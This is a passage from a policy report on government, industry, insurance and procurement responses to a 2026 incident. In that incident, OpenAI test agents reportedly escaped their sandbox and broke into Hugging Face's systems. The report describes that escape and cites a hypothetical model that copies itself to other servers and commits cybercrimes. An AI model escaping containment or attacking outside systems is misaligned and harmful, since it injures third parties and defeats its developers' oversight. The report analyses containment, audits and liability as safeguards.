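These are still voluntary pledges. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The pledges set a deadline for hiring auditors but none for the auditors to finish any work, and the companies agreed only to "aim" for the board meeting. The standards due in January are internal, so each company sets its own minimum.

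Setting a date still makes a commitment easier to check. The pledges that seven companies gave the White House in July 2023 were mostly too vague for anyone to tell on a given day whether a company had broken one. On 1 January 2027, a reporter will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor.

The FTC's part in the force could also matter more than the accord's wording suggests. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has often treated a broken public promise as deception. In the Equifax case, it used the company's own 48-hour patch rule to show carelessness. It could in principle take a similar approach to a developer that announced an auditor and then gave the auditor nothing to examine. As of early December it had given no sign of doing so, and its chairman was helping to run a scheme billed as voluntary.

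### The companies' own pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning (training by reward) runs, and accepted stricter controls that slowed its researchers. It took these steps within weeks, and no outside party could have ordered them. The steps were temporary, and the company decided when the risk had fallen enough to resume.

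Anthropic's pause was longer, and Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, he announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and began experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new model for research on making models more capable.

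Anthropic's delay came four months after the summer's break-ins and concerns the same sort of risk, but the break-ins may not have caused it. Amodei's denial is evidence that they didn't, although he had just taken the company public and had some reason to present the decision as foresight. The delay will probably have little effect on the wider race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

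### State and European investigations

State attorneys general enforce the frontier AI laws in California and New York, but those laws gave them little basis for acting against OpenAI. California officials had said in August that the Hugging Face break-in was not serious enough to be a reportable incident under SB 53, and New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois had also enacted a frontier law by October, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

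California may have one other route, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, whether or not an incident is reportable. OpenAI said in July that it would review the break-in under its framework. If the company had promised a level of security for internal testing and failed to provide it, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The outcome would depend on how specific the promise was.

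The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Commission may first have to establish that the AI Act applies. The act exempts some research, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe this exempts testing of unreleased models. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be sold. But an exemption meant for experiments inside a laboratory seems a poor fit for an experiment that broke into another company. The timing also slightly favours OpenAI, because the break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine developers like it.

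If the Commission fines either company, it will be the first penalty from any government over these incidents. The Commission would be applying a law that lawmakers finished two years before they happened.

### Three bills in early December

By the first week of December, Congress had three substantial bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

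| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, from both parties | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff placed inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main duty | Meet government safety standards before using a model internally or releasing it | Get approval before releasing a model | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
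| Sanctions | Civil penalties, emergency stop orders, blocked releases, and liability for harm to third parties | Refusal of approval | Blocked releases |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing scheme like the one for new drugs. Hashim and colleagues point out that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, although the June executive order had made government testing voluntary. A developer that depends on the administration's goodwill may treat a request to wait as an order, but a later president could drop the practice without anyone's approval. A statute would be harder to undo. The statutory rule for medical devices survived, while the software attestation was withdrawn.

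The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, and is the only one of the three that addresses the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The liability clause applies more directly to what happened in July. It would make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clear claim.

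The SAFE AI sponsors cited the break-ins. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 19 November 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer mentioned both recent incidents and experts' warnings. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

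The bill's main weakness is its start dates. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency stop orders, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, two years after the break-in. Government evaluators would need time to hire staff and write standards, as the shortage of assessors for defence contractors showed. But models improve a great deal in 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues also consider the wait the bill's biggest problem.

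None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In July the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and the Senate draft in September would have displaced state laws outright. The change lost the FRONTIER Act some Republican support, because Obernolte, who led the July version, had not signed on to the revised one, though Trahan was still talking to him.

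Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that kill-switch and other AI bills were still waiting in committee. Work on these bills will have to start again in the new year, when the present Congress ends and Democrats take control of both chambers. The article also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Support that broad usually means people have not yet had to choose between particular guardrails, and Congress has ignored larger majorities on other subjects.

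### What binds, and the comparison with SolarWinds

No measure that followed the break-ins had created a binding safety duty for an AI developer by 5 December 2026, with one doubtful exception.

| Response | Date | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Status on 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch bill | 23 July | 2 | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | 23 July | 2 | Proposed, since revised |
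| Senate duty-of-care draft | Reported 14 September | 55 | Proposed |
| White House accord | 29 September | 70 | Voluntary, no penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force | Announced 4 October | 75 | Operating |
| SAFE AI Act, draft text | 2 December | 134 | Proposed |
| Dates for auditors and controls | 3 December | 135 | Voluntary, no penalty |

It is doubtful whether the force's instruction to report incidents was a requirement. It sounded like an order, and a company that ignored it would annoy officials who can cause problems for its next release. But a reporting duty normally specifies what to report, the deadline and the penalty for failing to report, as SB 53 and the EU's code do. The binding rules on developers were California's and Europe's, and both predate July.

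President Biden signed his executive order responding to SolarWinds 150 days after FireEye disclosed the attack, which looked slow at the time. On 5 December 2026, 137 days had passed since OpenAI's announcement, so by that measure the response to the AI break-ins is not late. The White House also had a signed agreement with the companies in less than half the time the SolarWinds order took.

But the 2021 order required officials to carry out specific instructions by set deadlines, and the government could enforce them through its purchasing. Suppliers still had no duty to attest to anything until September 2022, 640 days after the SolarWinds disclosure, and their first forms were not due until June 2024. The government withdrew the requirement about nineteen months later. If a binding rule on outside audits also took 640 days, it would arrive in the spring of 2028. The SolarWinds victims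 also included nine federal agencies, and the government usually needs little persuading to act when it is attacked.

### Outside auditing and the four questions

Well before July, some developers were voluntarily allowing limited outside checks. The vetoed SB 1047, the EU's code and the Illinois bill had all called for outside auditing in some form, and Brundage and colleagues had proposed a detailed scheme.

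The incident revived the idea of independent audits, which predates it. The first version of the FRONTIER Act already included them, and its text was written too early to be a response. The September letter to the Senate cites the summer's incidents in arguing for compulsory audits, and the accord followed two weeks later. California had dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 only a year before. The break-ins probably explain why six companies accepted audits in 2026 after the industry had resisted them in 2025, although accepting was easier because the new version has no penalty.

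The demand to "hire an external auditor" is very vague, because it does not specify what the auditor may see, whom the auditor reports to or whether the public learns the result. A company could meet it at the lowest level of Brundage and colleagues' scheme, where auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. Outside auditors had also passed CardSystems and Hannaford.

An audit probably would not have prevented the break-in. The agents spent about four days inside Hugging Face, which a yearly visit would almost certainly have missed. A more thorough auditor would have had a better chance between late May and early July, when some OpenAI staff already knew that agents were reaching the internet. Someone whose job was to collect such reports and ask what had been done about them might have delayed the tests of 8 July. After the break-in, OpenAI let METR, which evaluates AI models, and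 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate its models' behaviour and publish their own report, which gave the public a second opinion.

### Containment and the four questions

Containing test environments was also an established practice. OpenAI routinely used sandboxes and described the one for ExploitGym as highly isolated. But no outside standard set how secure a sandbox had to be, and nobody outside the company tried to break out of one. Patching was similar before PCI DSS, when every competent firm did it but each decided for itself how quickly.

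Here the incident much more clearly caused the demand. Jacobs named escapes from test environments as a reason for the SAFE AI Act, and the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about containment. But no measure so far spells out a containment requirement. The accord's "technical safety controls" may include sealed test environments, depending on what each company puts in its plan at the end of December.

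The pending bills focus on evaluating models before release, and the SAFE AI Act would also require it before internal use. But the break-in happened during an evaluation. If a law requires more tests of hacking ability, developers will more often give capable models hacking tasks with their safeguards off. These tests are worth running, because nobody can set sensible safeguards without knowing what a model can do. They also need a rule about where they are run, and government and independent evaluators would need to follow it too.

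Developers currently face mostly indirect penalties for poor containment. OpenAI lost research time and some reputation, while Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems. The operators of the open resolvers used against Spamhaus had even less reason to care. A liability rule like the SAFE AI Act's would shift more of the cost to the developer and apply to companies outside the accord. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

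Of the measures proposed, containment would have most directly prevented the harm to Hugging Face, since agents with no route to the internet could not have reached it. But a rule that only required a sandbox would have changed nothing, because OpenAI already had one and trusted it. A useful rule would require someone to try to break out of the sandbox before each series of tests. It would also require staff to report any escape to a person with the power to stop the tests, the step that failed at OpenAI between May and July.

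## What insurers and government buyers require of AI in 2026

Insurers and government buyers can require a safeguard without a new law. Cyber insurers made multi-factor login almost compulsory for companies seeking cover, and federal buyers for a time made software suppliers sign security attestations. In 2026 most insurers either exclude AI losses or don't mention them in their policies, and the main US purchasing memo on language models is about political bias.

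### Three positions on AI losses

Insurers licensed by American states file much of their policy wording with regulators. Sasha Romanosky, who led the 2019 study of cyber policies, and Celine Robinson read these filings, AI incident databases, federal lawsuits and state laws for RAND, a research institute. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that they sorted insurers into three groups. One insurer can belong to different groups for different kinds of policy.

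| Position | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | W.R. Berkley, and insurers that adopt optional standard exclusions | Berkley's wording removes cover for using or developing AI, training staff on it and making public statements about it |
| Cover | Munich Re, AXA XL, Coalition, Armilla, AIUC | Cover ranges from a model's poor performance to payment fraud using deepfakes |
| Silent | The largest group | The policy neither promises nor refuses cover |

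The standard AI exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts forms for the whole industry. ISO forms appear in more than 80 per cent of US property and casualty policies. The AI exclusions became available in January 2026, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted them. RAND identified the silent insurers by elimination, so that group is less certain than the group that excludes AI. Specialist insurers also sell many policies that they don't have to file.

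If a clinic's chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose, a ten-year-old liability policy might cover the injury because it covers negligence and doesn't mention software, but the insurer might argue that it never priced this risk. RAND concluded that when a policy doesn't mention AI, cover remains possible but a dispute is more likely. Even insurers that discuss AI openly can be vague about which policy would pay. According to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), AXA XL named four kinds of AI loss in a September report and noted that each would involve different policies, but didn't specify which ones.

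More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80 per cent of the requests, according to the CSIS paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to, and AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to do so. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade body Big "I", reports that seven insurers made over 60 per cent of the filings, and that Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28 per cent, though AXA's specialist arm, AXA XL, sells cover for some AI risks. The London market has not followed the American one, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI*.

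The growing number of lawsuits explains the exclusions better than any single incident does. ISO was already drafting new exclusions for AI agents on 10 July, eleven days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Allen says the number of lawsuits grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, but RAND found that 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Among 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. Most of the lawsuits therefore provide little evidence about what will go wrong at an ordinary business that uses AI.

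### AIUC-1

At least one insurer makes AI safeguards a condition of cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, insures companies for up to $50 million if their AI agents are certified against a standard called AIUC-1. Outside evaluators check the agents every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI-generated voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

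This is the nearest AI equivalent of PCI DSS, and its quarterly checks are more frequent than the yearly assessments that card networks required. But a shop that failed PCI DSS risked losing the ability to take cards, whereas a company that fails AIUC-1 loses an insurance policy it was not required to buy. AIUC has a reason not to set the standard too high because it needs customers, though it pays the claims if the standard is too low.

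A few other insurers set milder conditions. Armilla requires regular assessments of a model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the model exceeds it. Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI. In September Beazley also confirmed that its cyber policies cover attacks that use AI (Jones, 2026, *Insurance sector begins to offer clarity on AI-related cyber claims*). This coverage helps victims but places no demands on AI developers.

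Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, a small part of a frontier developer's possible losses. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Insurers that cover so little can't easily tell a developer how to run its tests.

### Pricing a rare, shared loss

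The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, found that generative AI does worst on three tests of whether a risk is insurable: the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too large, and customers know much more than insurers about how they use the technology.

To illustrate the first problem, suppose an insurer sells $10 million of AI cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a full claim. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million, and would see more than twenty in fewer than one year in 500. After five years it would have seen about fifty claims, enough to estimate the yearly rate to within roughly 30 per cent.

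Now suppose all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model, and the only danger is a defect that would hit all of them at once. If that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in the bad one, which is a hundred years of premiums. It also can't work out the chance from its records:

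| True chance of the defect each year | Average yearly cost | Chance of ten years without a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | 99% |
| 1% | $100 million | 90% |
| 5% | $500 million | 60% |

Ten years without a disaster would be unsurprising in every row, so the insurer can't use that record to decide whether to charge $10 million or $500 million. One disaster in those ten years would hardly help, because by the usual statistical standard the record would then be consistent with any yearly chance of disaster between about 0.25 and 45 per cent.

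The few real AI losses are just as hard to summarize with an average. Allen lists Air Canada's loss of 812 Canadian dollars over a chatbot's wrong answer, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Their mean is about $409 million, but it falls to $45 million without Anthropic's settlement.

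Insurance for nuclear power divides the loss into layers. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, plant owners buy $500 million of private cover, and an industry pool brings the total above $16 billion. A July 2026 report by AIUC, with authors from insurers and AI companies, proposed a similar structure for AI, with about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and the government behind both. The report's severe scenario has $100 billion in direct losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, though this is not a forecast. The layers limit what an insurer can lose, but setting premiums still requires an estimate of the chance of disaster.

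### When insurers reduce accidents

Insurance gives customers less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard, and insurers counter it with prices and conditions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance prevents accidents only if those prices and conditions increase care more than moral hazard reduces it, and that this can happen only where companies were taking too little care before they were insured. Trout works at AIUC, which did not fund the research.

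Companies may take too little care for several reasons. A firm with $50 million in assets has little more to lose from a $1 billion accident than from a $50 million one. Competition can discourage safety research, because the company that pays for it shares the benefits with its rivals. An insurer that covers all the competing companies benefits from every accident the research prevents, which is why American car insurers fund crash tests. Founders may also be overconfident about disasters they have never experienced, and a premium makes them pay for the risk before a disaster happens.

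Trout expects insurers to add little where a faulty product mainly harms its buyers, since buyers can leave. He sees the most potential in rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders. His AI example is a model that, during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The damage was far below the $100 million minimum for Trout's category, but it was the same type of accident, with a victim that wasn't a customer of the product being tested.

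By his account, frontier AI has most of the conditions that give insurers something to correct. Developers are racing for market share, safety research has large upfront costs, and one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. He was surprised to find that developers' limited assets mattered less. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a $20 billion liability, about the most that insurers could cover for one company, though some start-ups could not. He also doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if they had to hold $20 billion in cash. His view of how they would act is a guess, but the leading developers have grown a great deal since then, which strengthens the point about assets.

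The industry does not yet have insurers that can do this correcting. Existing policies almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against the catastrophes that Trout thinks insurers could do most to prevent. He proposes a law that would make a few leading developers buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Developers could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the parent would then be supervising itself.

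A single insurer avoids a problem that cyber insurance had after 2022, when competition made it risky for insurers to add new requirements. It would also be a powerful private body, since refusing to insure a developer would amount to shutting it down. A mutual owned by the companies it supervises might be reluctant to do that, but each owner would be paying for the others' accidents, giving it a reason to object to a reckless rival.

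Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical because of cyber insurers' poor record. In a 2025 study that Allen summarises, they call on regulators to make companies report AI incidents in a standard form instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, are more relaxed. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber risks. If they are right, insurers will eventually have claims data for everyday failures, but not for Trout's catastrophes.

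### Whether exclusions make companies more careful

Exclusions can in principle make companies safer, because an uninsured company bears the whole loss and so has more reason to prevent it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes business advisers telling companies without cover to keep people in charge of important decisions, maintain an inventory of AI systems, record what the systems do and have outsiders test them for bias. Worried boards can adopt these safety practices without a law requiring them. Exclusions also leave a gap that specialist insurers can fill, as happened with cyber insurance.

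Exclusions may do little to improve AI safety, because an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to ask about it on its form, visit the customer or learn from the claims. Allen calls this "regulating by withdrawal". Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer with excellent safeguards gets the same treatment as one with none. Under the ransomware checklist, by contrast, a company could get its cover back by installing multi-factor login.

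AI exclusions also put pressure on the wrong company, the one using the model rather than the one that developed it. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the previous twelve months' fees, with exceptions such as copyright claims, and other developers offer similar terms. A clinic whose insurer excludes AI can stop its chatbot from giving advice about doses, but it can't retrain the model. The developer can, but the exclusion affects it only if customers leave. A small clinic may also go bankrupt before it has paid an injured patient.

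The case against exclusions seems stronger for frontier AI, while the case for them is reasonable for businesses that can use AI less. Allen overstates the problem when he argues that for most companies an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden, since most small businesses have no cyber insurance and still use computers. His remedies include a federal incident database and licensed private bodies to verify AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that paid for the paper. Connecticut has passed a law for a voluntary pilot of this kind of verification from July 2027. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Allen answers that the state would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, but this deals with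 only part of the objection because developers would still choose their verifiers.

Neil Kessler, who runs the broker CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognise the risk but will be hard to persuade to spend money on it (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

### What government buyers ask for

US agencies follow several purchasing memos for AI. The most specific to language models is M-26-04, which the White House budget office issued in December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Suppliers must provide models that meet two principles, truthfulness and political neutrality. They must also provide an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate either principle. Agencies must make compliance material to payment, so a supplier that lies about it could face the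 kind of fraud claim that defence contractors have faced over cybersecurity.

Two memos from April 2025 deal more directly with safety. M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, such as a system that largely decides whether someone receives a benefit. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep a person overseeing it. Otherwise the agency must stop using it, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. M-25-22 directs agencies to buy AI on terms that let them do this monitoring.

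Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is older and requires more outside scrutiny. Since 2020, federal departments have had to score a new system's likely impact before using it to make or support decisions about people. They must also test its data for bias and have experts review all but the lowest-impact systems. When a department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it and let outsiders audit it.

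| | M-26-04 | M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | None required, though a model card may report some | The agency tests high-impact systems | The department tests for bias and other faults |
| Outside audit | None | None required | Expert review, and a right to audit bought software |
| Incident reports by the supplier | Only a channel for users' complaints about outputs | No general duty | No general duty |

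These rules protect people from the government's use of AI. They do not cover what a developer does in its laboratory, so a company could comply with all of them while its agents were escaping from a test. By contrast, the software attestation that the budget office withdrew in January 2026 did cover how suppliers built their products.

In the best-known use of American buying power over AI in 2026, the Pentagon tried to get Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. Early in the year it wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a step meant to keep its products out of defence work. Anthropic went to court. The dispute showed that a large buyer can put heavy pressure on a frontier developer to loosen or tighten its restrictions,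 depending on what the buyer wants.

The government buys AI from several of the six companies that signed the White House accord and could have written their promises into its contracts. A company that failed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December would then have been in breach, and a false statement about having done so could have led to a fraud claim.
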